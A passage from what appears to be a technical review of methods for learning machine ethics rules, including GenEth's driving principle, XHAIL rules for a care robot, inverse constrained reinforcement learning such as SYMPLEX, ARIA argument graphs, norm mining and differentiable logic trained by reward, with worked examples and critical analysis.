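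Adding a patient who does not respond at all produced another contradiction, which the ethicist resolved with a fourth feature, interaction. The contradiction check is the best part of GenEth because it makes experts say what they think distinguishes two cases, which they might otherwise never put into words. But it does not separate real moral distinctions from excuses. If an ethicist judged two similar patients differently because she was tired, she could always find some feature that one has and the other lacks, and the program would infer a duty from it.

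### Six driving cases

The main example in the 2014 paper is the car that can take control from its driver. Anderson and Anderson use five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. The scores and differentials below follow that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave the driver in charge | Better action | Differentials |
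|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to a hospital with a passenger | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
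| 4. The driver brakes for a bale of hay, and the vehicle close behind will hit the car | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

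The scores already contain a good deal of moral judgment, some of it odd. Leaving the driver in charge scores −2 for harm when another vehicle is about to hit the car from behind, but only −1 when the car is about to run someone over.

GenEth turns these cases into a principle by raising lower bounds on the duty differentials. If there is a single duty, which the better action satisfies and the worse one violates, the differential is 2. Swapping the two actions gives a negative case with a differential of −2. GenEth starts with the rule "differential ≥ −2", which covers every case, and raises the bound to −1, which excludes the negative case. The resulting rule can also apply to new cases with differentials other than 2, which the rule "differential = 2" could not.

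Case 1 of the driving example involves the first three duties, so GenEth starts with bounds of (−2, −2, −2). These cover both the positive case (0, 0, 2) and its reverse, (0, 0, −2). Raising the autonomy bound to −1 excludes the reverse, so the principle after one case is "autonomy ≥ −1".

Case 2 adds the positive example (0, 2, −2) and the negative example (0, −2, 2). The old principle wrongly covers the negative example because its autonomy differential is 2. GenEth raises the lane bound to −1 to exclude it, but the resulting part still does not cover the new positive example, whose autonomy differential is −2. GenEth therefore adds a second part, "lane ≥ 1", joined to the first by "or".

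Case 3 introduces speed and harm, but the existing principle already handles it. The reverse of case 4, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), slips through the part about autonomy, so GenEth adds the condition "harm ≥ −3" there and a new part, "collision ≥ 1", to cover case 4 itself. After all six cases, the principle has five parts:

```
1. lane ≥ 1
2. collision ≥ 1
3. harm ≥ 1
4. speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
5. lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1 and speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1
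```

An action is preferable if it satisfies at least one part of the principle. The principle covers all six cases and none of their reverses, as it should.

| Case | Covered by | Why no part covers the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | part 5 | autonomy is −2, and no other duty favours the action |
| 2 | part 1 | lane is −2, too low for part 5 |
| 3 | part 3 | speed is 2, but harm is −2, too low for part 4 |
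| 4 | parts 2 and 3 | harm is −4, too low for part 5 |
| 5 | part 4 | speed is −4, too low for part 5 |
| 6 | part 3 | harm is −2, too low for part 5 |

(The paper's commentary swaps the numbers of the parts that cover cases 1 and 5.) The principle is therefore complete and consistent on its training cases. Anderson and Anderson say informally that staying in one's lane is important, that the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and that it should prevent speeding unless someone may be speeding to save a life.

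### What the principle implies for new cases

That summary is milder than the formula, because Part 1 makes staying in lane sufficient regardless of the other four duties. The calculations under this heading were done for this reference and do not appear in the Andersons' papers.

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of the car, and the car has three options. It can take control and hold its lane, which will badly injure the cyclist (A). It can take control and edge partly over the line, which will avoid the cyclist (B). Or it can leave the driver in charge, who is already braking in lane and will probably spare the cyclist serious injury (C). Plausible scores, all within GenEth's ranges, would be:

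| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Take control, hold the lane | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| B. Take control, cross the line | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| C. Leave the driver in charge | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing A with B gives (0, 1, 0, 0, −4). The lane differential is 1, so part 1 makes A preferable to B. The reverse comparison, (0, −1, 0, 0, 4), satisfies part 3, so B is also preferable to A. The two presumably rank equal, because Anderson and Anderson say that a principle sorts actions into groups of equal preference. If so, the principle ranks keeping neatly to the lane as equal to saving the cyclist from grave injury.

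The tie matters because a machine using the principle could choose either action. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* (Anderson and Anderson) describes a system, tried out in a prototype eldercare robot, that sorts its possible actions and may choose any action in the top group. In an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson says that if competing duties are very closely tied when time runs out, the machine can choose either. That is sensible for close calls, but this tie arises because the ethicist never judged a case in which lane-keeping and harm conflicted.

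Such ties are common. The five duties allow 18,225 combinations of differentials, and in 12,995 of them, about 71%, both the combination and its reverse satisfy the principle. The six verdicts therefore leave most of the possible combinations undecided. This percentage doesn't estimate how often a car would be undecided, because many of these combinations would never occur on a road.

Adding C exposes a second problem. The relation is not transitive, although Anderson and Anderson say that a principle can define a transitive one and rely on this for sorting. B compared with C gives (0, −1, −2, 0, 1), which satisfies part 3, so A is preferable to B and B is preferable to C. But A compared with C gives (0, 0, −2, 0, −3), which satisfies no part, while the reverse satisfies part 3, so C is preferable to A. A program that sorted the list A, B, C by comparing neighbours would leave it unchanged,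 with A at the top and C at the bottom.

A weighted sum avoids this problem because it gives every action a single total, and totals always form a consistent ranking. In the driving example, weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the usual order, reproduce all six verdicts and give A a total of −3, B 3 and C 5. The proof that weights fail for MedEthEx does not apply to these cases, so here the Andersons gave up a guaranteed ranking without needing to. However, raising the weight on harm to 10 also fits the six verdicts and puts B ahead of C. Six cases are too few to settle what the car should do for the cyclist, whichever format the principle takes.

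Anderson and Anderson say that the principle comes from relatively few cases and does not cover everything a driving system would have to do. GenEth also suggests what sort of case to enter next. If the ethicist entered the cyclist case and chose B over A, the comparison of A with B would become a negative example, and GenEth would have to tighten part 1, for instance by adding a harm condition or raising the lane bound to 2. But under part 2, preventing a collision is also sufficient by itself, so damage to a car can tie with grave harm to a person until someone enters a case comparing the two. The algorithm checks its principle only against pairs of actions that an ethicist has judged. It never checks whether the answers for three or more actions are consistent with each other.

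### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the principles, Anderson and Anderson devised an Ethical Turing Test, named after Alan Turing's proposal for testing machine intelligence. An ethicist and the system answer the same questions about ethical dilemmas, and the system passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. Anderson and Anderson do not say what number would be significant.

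The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists took it, which gave 140 answers. The system's answers matched 123 of these, or 88%, which the Andersons call promising.

About 60% of the questions were training cases. For example, the test reused all six driving cases and added two new ones, one about a driver slightly over the speed limit and one about a driver braking for a bale of hay. On a training case the system will repeat the verdict it learned from, so a match shows that another ethicist shares that verdict, which is useful evidence of consensus. Only the other 40% or so of the questions test whether the system can generalise, but the 88% figure covers both kinds of question.

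One of the five ethicists was also a member of the project and agreed with the system on all 28 questions. The other four disagreed with it 3, 3, 4 and 7 times, so they agreed on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%. If each question offered only the two actions in its dilemma, someone answering at random would agree with the system about half the time, so 85% would be well above chance.

The Andersons' main defence is that there was no question on which most of the ethicists disagreed with the system. All five agreed with it on 17 of the 28 questions, and most agreed on the other 11. The Andersons conclude that there was a consensus on all 28.

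The claim about majorities is correct, but it depends on the project's own ethicist more than it seems to. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, since three would have been a majority. Two ethicists must therefore have dissented on six questions and one on the other five. The project's ethicist never dissented, so on those six questions the four outsiders split two against two, which is hard to call a consensus.

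The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering a refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to hand such a sensitive decision to a machine, and that agreement was clearer in the other three areas. They may be right, but this is the dilemma MedEthEx addresses, and in 2006 Anderson and colleagues chose biomedical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in other areas of applied ethics. If four ethicists can disagree about cases there, builders of such systems should measure agreement in each new area before relying on it.

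Anderson and Anderson expect more agreement if the questions describe the ethically relevant features more explicitly. That is probably right, since an ethicist who reads that a refusal is "not fully autonomous" has less to disagree about than one who reads what the patient said. Rewording would make the test a better check of how the principle weighs the features, but it would also make it harder to tell whether ethicists would identify the same features themselves. Anderson and Anderson also suggest giving each clause a degree of certainty, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases, which would at least record dissent. GenEth can already locate a disagreement if each side enters its own features and scores, but the test collected only the ethicists' choices of action, so the results don't show whether the dissenters saw different features in those cases or weighed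 the same ones differently.

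## Can rules with exceptions be learned from records of conduct?

GenEth needs an ethicist to score every action on every duty. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, doubt that anyone can grade duties from −2 to 2, and prefer to learn from ordinary facts about what people did. In some records a teacher has marked each act as ethical or unethical, while others show only what competent people did, so the learner has to infer what they were avoiding.

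### A care robot and the insulin

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a robot, Hal, in a care home where many residents have diabetes. Carla asks Hal to fetch her some insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal has no rule for this, so it consults Robin, a human teacher who acts as its moral judge. Robin asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic, because taking insulin from a diabetic could harm him. The training data for this rule are six cases, each about a resident who has insulin at a certain time.

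| Resident | Time | Does Hal have a record that the resident is not diabetic? | Verdict on taking the insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | no | unethical |
| p1 | 5 | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 2 | yes | not unethical |
| p2 | 7 | no | unethical |
| p4 | 3 | yes | not unethical |
| p5 | 4 | no | unethical |

The learning program is XHAIL, an ILP system that returns ASP rules. The user supplies mode declarations, which list the predicates that may appear in a rule's conclusion and conditions. In the first of three steps, abduction, XHAIL finds the conclusions it has to explain, which here are the three "unethical" verdicts. In the second, deduction, it builds the most detailed clause it can for each verdict, using every permitted condition that was true in that case. For p1 at time 1, the conditions are that p1 is a person, that 1 is a time, and that Hal cannot prove p1 is not diabetic.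 Replacing the names and times with variables makes the three clauses identical.

In the third step, induction, XHAIL deletes as many clauses and conditions as it can while still matching all six verdicts. It can drop two of the identical clauses. It has to keep the condition about diabetes, because without it the rule would also condemn the three acts that the teacher allowed. The result is:

```
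unethical(take_insulin_from, P, T) ← person(P), time(T), not not_diabetic(P, T)
```

The double negative is deliberate. The predicate `not_diabetic` holds when Hal has a record that the resident is not diabetic, and the `not` in front of it is negation as failure. Taking insulin is therefore unethical by default, and such a record creates the exception. If Hal has no record of whether Dave is diabetic, it leaves his insulin alone. The rule for the household robot with the dirty camera did the opposite and treated a missing fact about a child as permission.

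Hal's other rule makes that mistake too. Robin teaches it, again from six cases, that helping a resident to go out is unethical if the resident has COVID-19:

```
unethical(go_out, P, T) ← positive(P, T), go_out(P, T), person(P), time(T)
```

If nobody has tested the resident, Hal cannot prove `positive` and finds nothing wrong with the outing. Hal is cautious about unknown diabetes but not about unknown infection, only because the diabetes predicate records good news and the infection predicate records bad news. Dyoub and colleagues also say that Hal would refuse to help Sara get to the gym if she had tested positive two days earlier. But the printed rule applies only if Sara is positive at the time of her request, so Hal would need another rule about how long a positive result remains valid. One training verdict even conflicts with that refusal, since the teacher allowed a resident who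 was positive at time 2 to go out at time 3.

The insulin rule is readable and fits its cases, but XHAIL had few candidate rules to search. The mode declarations offered one informative predicate, so XHAIL could only learn that taking insulin is always wrong, never wrong, wrong when the record exists, or wrong when it doesn't. The rule doesn't account for whether Dave agrees or how badly Carla needs the insulin, because no available predicate describes either.

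### Exceptions in customer service

The earlier work by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi uses the same three steps to judge how employees talk to customers. In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee praises it as environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. They regard this as a breach of honesty. XHAIL receives three unethical answers and two acceptable ones and returns this rule:

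```
unethical(V) ← sensitive_slogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V)
```

An emotive slogan is therefore unethical unless it is relevant. The exception is sensible, but the examples don't require it. All three unethical answers contain a slogan and are irrelevant, while both acceptable ones contain no slogan and are relevant. "Every sensitive slogan is unethical" fits the five examples equally well and is shorter, so XHAIL's bias towards short rules should have favoured it. One more example would justify the exception, such as one in which a customer asks about a product's environmental impact and the employee truthfully replies that it is low.

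Four of the five answers are placeholders with names like "xxx" and "zzz", so the example shows that the software runs, but not that it can learn the ethics of customer service. Learning this rule took 1.7 seconds on a laptop. When Dyoub and colleagues added two more situations, one about confidentiality and one about criticising competitors, the total rose to 9.4 seconds, and the induction step went from 0.055 to 8.8 seconds. They acknowledge that XHAIL scales poorly and has to relearn everything from the full set of examples whenever a new case arrives.

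The rule about competitors also lacks an exception it needs. It treats passing on negative information about another company as unethical, and Dyoub and colleagues intend this to apply even when the information is true. An employee who knows that a rival's heater has caught fire in several homes would break the rule by warning a customer who is about to buy one.

Exceptions are often discovered only after an agent has been working for a while, so having to relearn the rules from the beginning is a drawback. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, therefore tried ILED, an ILP system that revises its current rules as cases arrive. They entered cases for a sales chatbot one at a time. The first four went as follows.

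| New case | Verdict | What the rules condemn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without supporting evidence | unethical | every answer |
| It makes a claim that has supporting evidence | not unethical | answers that lack supporting evidence |
| It tells the customer "without our product you become fat", which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | the same as before |
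| It exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | answers that lack supporting evidence, and answers that spread a false belief |

After the first case, the program classed every answer as unacceptable because it had no example of an acceptable one. The second case supplied a counterexample, so the program added a condition from a more detailed clause it had stored during the first. In the third case, the existing rule did not cover the message about becoming fat, because nobody had recorded that the message lacked evidence. The clause that covers it appeared only after the fourth case.

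The final rules also lack a prohibition on emotional manipulation, which the experiment set out to teach. Dyoub and colleagues say that it is unethical to manipulate customers by arousing fear or sadness, but the fourth verdict accepts an answer that exploits emotions, and the program learned from that verdict. The resulting rules place no limit on how much a chatbot may frighten a customer, provided that it has evidence and spreads no falsehoods. Because the rules are readable, people can at least notice the omission.

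The 2019 experiment used a small set of invented examples, and Dyoub and colleagues report no accuracy figures for it or for the care robot. In the care robot work, they name the scarcity of examples as one of their main challenges. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues have since implemented an application that monitors people and chatbots in an online customer service chat for breaches of the company's code. But these experiments don't show how well the learned rules would work on a conversation that nobody had prepared for them.

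### Working out what experts avoid

Labelling takes a teacher's time, but recordings of competent drivers or nurses may already exist, and inverse constrained reinforcement learning tries to learn from them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the method as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the implicit constraints they follow. Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, whereas this method aims to find what the experts would not do for any ordinary reward.

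An early version, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Suppose a courier can choose among ten equally good routes, but a hundred recorded trips use only four of them. With no constraint, a learner should expect each route on one trip in ten. If it assumes that a bridge shared by five of the unused routes is closed, it should expect each of the remaining five on one trip in five. This makes every recorded trip twice as likely, so the closed bridge is a good explanation. But closing the last unused route as well would raise the probability of each recorded trip to one in four. Maximising likelihood alone always favours forbidding whatever the experts did not happen to do, so such a method also needs a criterion for when to stop adding constraints.

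In the 2023 workshop paper *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens look for forbidden states only among those that an unconstrained agent would visit. They first train an agent by reinforcement learning with no constraint, while a neural network learns what the experts' states typically look like. A state is suspected of being forbidden if the unconstrained agent visits it and it looks unlike anything in the experts' records. A second network, whose contents people can read as logic, then learns a rule that separates the suspected states from ordinary ones.

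In the test, an agent crosses a square field from the bottom left to the top right, and part of the field is closed. The learned rule forbids any position where x < 10.9 and y > 7.6. Accuracy is the area where the learned and true zones overlap, divided by the total area that either covers, so a perfect match scores 1. The test also included demonstrators who ignored the closure and walked straight across.

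| Demonstrators who break the constraint | Learned forbidden zone | Match with the true zone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method copes with up to 20% of violators. That is generous, because at 20% a third of the combined area of the learned and true zones lies in only one of them. With 20% of violators the learned zone spreads well beyond its original edge, but with 30% it shrinks to a strip along the top. A robot that learned from drivers, a third of whom were speeding, could therefore end up with almost no speed limit.

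The same team's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* uses ILP instead of a neural network to learn the rules. It induced compact logic programs for a traffic simulator and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a larger disc may not go on a smaller one. An RL agent then used these programs as prior knowledge. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, object that such methods learn only hard constraints. If experts later do something that a learned rule forbids, the method cannot adjust the rule.

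### "Stay on the road", and the pothole

Deane and Ray's own system, SYMPLEX, takes two inputs: a set of expert trajectories and a model of the environment without constraints. A neural network estimates how much future reward each action would bring, and so proposes the actions it considers best. SYMPLEX then repeats a cycle:

1. It looks for an action that the network considers best in some state but that the experts never took there. This pair of a state and an action becomes a "seed" constraint.
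2. An ILP system called ACUITY generalises the seeds into logical rules.
3. SYMPLEX treats every state and action covered by the rules as invalid and subtracts a penalty from the network's reward for it. Newer rules carry larger penalties.
4. The network relearns its policy under the new penalties, which may produce another seed.

Suppose the shortest way to the goal runs across a field. The network steers the car from the road at square (3, 4) into the field at (4, 4), which no expert did, so that move becomes a seed. A rule against ever driving east would cover the seed, but would also forbid many moves that the experts make. ACUITY's actual rule refers to the road instead:

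```
invalid(A) ← at(A, B, C), go(A, D), move(B, C, D, E, F), not on_road(E, F)
```

A is a pair of a state and an action. The clause makes A invalid if the car is at square (B, C), goes in direction D, and would arrive at a square (E, F) that is not on the road. SYMPLEX has generalized a ban on one move at one square into a rule that applies on any map. It also learned not to enter a junction on a red light.

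Deane and Ray then gave the system a larger map, a grid of 10 by 10 squares, with a pothole that blocks the road. The experts on this map leave the road, pass the pothole and return. The network has learned to stay on the road and prefers to drive straight ahead, which no expert does here, so this move becomes a new seed. The resulting rule makes it invalid to be just before the pothole and not turn in direction D, presumably the way around it:

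```
invalid(A) ← at(A, B, C), before_pothole(B, C, D), not go(A, D)
```

If both rules were hard constraints, the car would have no legal move and would never reach its goal. If breaking a rule carries a penalty instead, the car can choose the smaller penalty. For example, if the penalty is 5 points for each move off the road and 20 for ignoring the pothole rule, the car takes a detour with two moves off the road because the total penalty is only 10.

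This works, but the exception is not written in the rules. The first clause still forbids ever leaving the road, and the second doesn't mention overriding the first. Someone who read only the two clauses would conclude that the car is stuck, because they omit the penalty sizes that determine what it does. The car's choice also depends on the length of the detour. If the detour took five moves off the road, the penalties would total 25 points and the car would drive into the pothole, even though neither clause had changed.

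The order of learning also determines which rule takes priority when two conflict. Later rules are often exceptions, since people tend to meet the ordinary case first, so giving later rules more weight is a reasonable guess. Lawyers use a similar principle when a new statute conflicts with an old one. But a rule can also be learned late only because the situation that reveals it is rare in the records. A car that first learned not to endanger cyclists and later learned not to cross a solid line would give the rule about the line more weight.

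A user can help make the exception explicit in the learned rule. Deane and Ray suggest that the user could reject ACUITY's first proposal and direct the search towards clauses that mention the pothole, or give it an example that shows why the exception matters. The clause about staying on the road might then end with `not before_pothole(B, C, D)`, like the default rules from the care home. This works only if someone has already defined `before_pothole`. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still assumes that the user specifies the predicates and that a given function links them to what the robot senses. It also breaks each task into an ordered list of smaller rules to learn, because searching for one program for the whole task quickly becomes unmanageable.

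The published abstract on SYMPLEX reports this case study but no table of performance. Fuller results came later in 2025. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) reports that the approach learned hard constraints in simulated traffic more efficiently and more accurately than existing methods. Deane's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction*, adds a test in Pac-Man, where the learned rules achieved compliance similar to that of earlier systems with hand-written rules. The thesis also reports a user study in which people without expertise in ILP refined the rules through a visual interface. These comparisons are encouraging for rules without exceptions. For rules with exceptions, the main finding is that the system can keep learning when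 new demonstrations contradict old rules, but this does not show that it usually finds the right exception.

### Two graphs for the same choices

Alcaraz developed ARIA to supply the exceptions for a larger agent architecture. ARIA represents these exceptions as a graph of arguments. Its input is a table of situations, each labelled with whether a person or program took a certain action. Each attribute-value pair, such as "legal = yes", becomes a possible argument. A special argument, the target τ, stands for taking the action. Another, λ, can only attack τ, so an argument that attacks λ favours the action.

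The following graph is an invented example about a self-driving car that must hit one of two groups. In it, τ means that the car spares the first group.

```
λ                attacks  τ
legal = yes      attacks  λ
children = less  attacks  legal = yes
```

"Legal = yes" means that the first group is crossing legally, and "children = less" means that sparing the second group would kill fewer children. To judge a case, ARIA removes every argument that does not match the facts. It then accepts each argument that has no remaining attacker, rejects whatever that argument attacks, and repeats. If the first group is crossing legally and the number of children is equal, "legal = yes" has no attacker. ARIA accepts it and rejects λ, which leaves τ without an attacker, so the car spares the first group. If "children = less" also holds, ARIA rejects "legal = yes" and keeps λ, so the car spares the second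 group. The graph expresses a default rule: spare the first group if it is crossing legally, unless sparing the second would kill fewer children.

ARIA searches for a graph by starting with τ alone and adding or changing one attack at a time. It tries to minimise this score:

```
h = number of wrong predictions + (number of attacks) / (number of possible arguments)²
```

The second term is always smaller than 1, so a graph with fewer errors ranks above any graph with more, however complicated it is. If two graphs have the same number of errors, the one with fewer attacks ranks higher.

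Alcaraz tested ARIA on 200 cases from the Moral Machine survey, each described by five attributes. Three record whether the second outcome harms more, fewer or the same number of people, children and animals, and two record whether each group is crossing legally. Each attribute has three values, which together with τ and λ gives 17 possible arguments, so an extra attack adds only 1/289 to the score.

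Alcaraz ran the basic version of ARIA and a "bipolar" version, in which arguments can also support one another. The graph from each version predicted 98.4% of the test choices correctly. ARIA's other experiments kept 30% of the data for testing. If this one did too, there were about 60 test cases, and each graph mispredicted about one.

In one case, the car can spare either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally, and both graphs lead it to spare the two. The explanation extracted from the basic graph cites the legal crossing and the equal number of children in the two groups. Alcaraz takes this to mean that a difference in the number of children could have changed the decision. The explanation from the bipolar graph cites only the legal crossing, which nothing in that graph can override. In the bipolar version, ARIA accepts any argument that has at least one accepted supporter,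 whatever attacks it.

So legal crossing is a reason that other considerations can defeat in one graph, but it is decisive in the other. If the five people crossing illegally were toddlers who had run into the road, the decision under the bipolar graph would still be to sacrifice them. Philosophers would regard this as a serious moral difference, but it doesn't show up in the accuracy figures. If each graph made one error, they can have disagreed on at most two test cases.

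The extracted explanations help less than one might expect. The bipolar explanation is one item shorter, but it does not mark the legal crossing as unbeatable. Alcaraz considers this a limitation of the method, which does not distinguish between defending a conclusion by defeating its attackers and defending it by direct support. The two graphs produce identical explanations in another case, where the people the car spares are crossing legally and include more children than the other group.

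Two models can be equally accurate but follow different ethics when the records contain few cases in which the relevant considerations conflict. The slogans had the same problem, since two rules fitted all five answers, but nobody would have trusted a fit to so few examples. A score of 98.4% looks much more reassuring. Here, five attributes with three values each allow only 243 combinations, so a computer could run both graphs on all of them and list the disagreements for people to judge. With dozens of attributes there would be too many combinations to list, but a search could still find some disagreements.

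Even then, the people might disagree with one another. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) points out that one person may hold contradictory norms, and that inverse reinforcement learning will infer a single reward that may be a compromise between them. Pooling survey answers adds conflicts between people, so a graph that predicts the pooled choices well might describe a morality that none of the respondents holds.

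### When nobody does it, is it forbidden?

A system that learns from conduct can learn bad conduct, as Tay did. Dyoub and colleagues avoid this by having a teacher judge each act, so their method has the same problems as learning from expert verdicts. SYMPLEX needs experts whose conduct is worth imitating. If a taxi company's experienced drivers refuse to stop in a poor neighbourhood, a learner could infer a constraint against stopping there, which would accurately describe what the drivers do but not what they should do.

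Prohibitions are also hard to learn from a record that contains only good conduct. Nobody in the care home has juggled the insulin bottles or watered the plants with tea, but only the juggling would endanger a resident. An act may be missing from the record because it is forbidden, pointless or unpleasant, or because nobody thought of it. Alcaraz reviews about 35 approaches to norm mining (extracting norms from observed behaviour, databases or text) and notes that methods based on observation may miss prohibitions when everyone complies, because there are no violations to detect.

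One reply is to ask how tempting the missing act was. Baert and colleagues do this by suspecting that a place is forbidden only if an unconstrained agent would visit it. Alcaraz describes a related method by Cranefield and colleagues, which uses Bayesian inference to compare the odds that a norm exists with the odds that it doesn't. Suppose people would cut across a lawn on 40% of their walks if they were free to, and on 5% if there were a rule against it. If nobody crosses on ten walks, the probability of that record is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, without the rule and 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, with it. The record therefore multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 99.

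This handles the case of the plants and the tea well, because nobody was tempted. But the inference depends on the 40% figure. If the lawn is muddy and people would cross it on only 5% of walks anyway, the same record is no evidence for a rule. SYMPLEX has the same problem, because its seeds are the actions its network ranks best. If its reward leaves out the mud, or the driver's wish to avoid a steep hill, it will learn a preference as a prohibition. To work out what is forbidden, the method needs an estimate of what people would do if nothing were forbidden, which is easier to get for a car in a simulator than for a nurse in a hospital.

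Another way to tell a norm from a habit is to watch how others react. Some of the methods Alcaraz reviews track sanctions such as scoldings, fines and complaints. Other methods look for steps missing from an expected sequence, or infer a person's plan and identify which ways of carrying it out the person avoids. Sanctions are more direct evidence than either, but they are rare in a well-behaved community, and people also punish harmless behaviour they dislike.

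The number of people in the record matters too. If one expert always parks facing north, this could be a rule of the road or a personal habit. Many of the reviewed methods compare people or count how many behave the same way, and Alcaraz concludes that telling a personal norm from a social one by observing a single agent is still an open problem. SYMPLEX learns from a set of trajectories, so it would matter whether twenty trajectories came from twenty drivers or from one driver.

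A learner can also learn from what people say. Some methods treat a pattern in behaviour as a candidate norm and accept it only after other members of the community confirm it. Others extract norms from text. One tool in Alcaraz's review, Norms Miner, searches the bug reports of open-source software projects. It found 74% of the norms in those reports, and 73% of its identifications were correct. Olson's doctoral thesis, *A Formal Theory of Norms*, presents a logic for deriving from people's statements which norms they believe in, and for detecting and resolving conflicts between those statements.

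Statements can express a prohibition that everyone obeys, which conduct cannot, and they can include the reason for it. However, Alcaraz observes that methods that rely on communication tend to be the most complex to build. This may no longer be true of the language part of the task, since language models now hold such conversations easily.

Finally, an agent can try the act and see what happens. Alcaraz describes this as efficient and fairly easy to implement, but the agent has to violate a norm, usually several times, before it learns that the norm exists.

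## Can an agent discover ethical rules by trial and error?

An agent can also learn from rewards and penalties alone, without a teacher's verdicts to copy or an expert to watch. Logical rules are hard to learn this way. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many tiny adjustments to numbers, but a rule either contains the condition "no child is present" or it doesn't, so the agent cannot add the condition slightly and check whether its reward goes up.

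Researchers get around this by letting a rule include each condition to some degree during training. After training, they round each degree to yes or no, which leaves an ordinary rule.

### A rule with adjustable parts

Payani and Fekri (2019), in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks*, give every possible condition a membership weight m between 0 and 1. At 1 the condition belongs to the rule, and at 0 it does not. Each condition also has a truth value x, which is 1 if it is true, 0 if it is false, and somewhere between if the agent is unsure. AND and OR then become smooth functions:

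```
soft AND = (1 − m₁(1 − x₁)) × (1 − m₂(1 − x₂)) × …
soft OR  = 1 − (1 − m₁x₁) × (1 − m₂x₂) × …
```

In the soft AND, a condition with m = 0 contributes a factor of 1 whether it is true or false, so it has no effect. A condition with m = 1 contributes a factor of x, so the whole product is 0 if the condition is false. When every m and x is 0 or 1, the two functions are ordinary AND and OR. Between these values they change gradually, so a program can calculate how a small change in any weight would change the result. To keep m between 0 and 1, the program adjusts an unlimited number w and sets m = 1/(1 + e^(−cw)), where c is a constant of at least 1. To allow "not", it adds 1 − x as an input for each condition.

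In 2019 Payani and Fekri trained these weights on positive and negative examples, as other ILP systems do. In *Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (2020), they trained the weights on reward instead. The value of each action's rule is that action's score, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. The agent picks actions according to these probabilities, and the policy gradient method changes the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

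To see how this produces a rule, suppose the household robot is holding a knife and perceives whether someone asked for it and whether a child is present. The robot earns 1 point for handing the knife over if someone asked and no child is present, loses 1 point for handing it over in any other situation, and earns nothing for keeping it. There are four possible conditions ("asked", "nobody asked", "child present" and "no child"), and all four weights start at 0.5. In any situation two of the conditions are true and two are false, so the soft AND is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For simplicity, let this value be the probability that the robot hands over the knife.

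Now someone asks for the knife while a child is present. The false conditions are "nobody asked" and "no child". Raising the weight of either one lowers the probability of handing over the knife, at a rate of 0.5. Handing it over loses the agent a point here, so both weights should rise by the same amount. The penalty doesn't indicate whether the request or the child was the problem.

The other situations settle that. When someone asks and no child is present, handing over the knife earns a point, so the weights of the false conditions, "nobody asked" and "child present", should go down at the same rate of 0.5. Adding up all four situations, the pushes on "nobody asked" and "child present" cancel, while "asked" and "no child" each get a total push of 1. If each round changes every weight by 0.2 times its total push, with limits at 0 and 1, the weights develop like this:

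| Round | Weights of "asked" and "no child" | Weights of "nobody asked" and "child present" | Chance of handing over: asked, no child | Chance of handing over: asked, child present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
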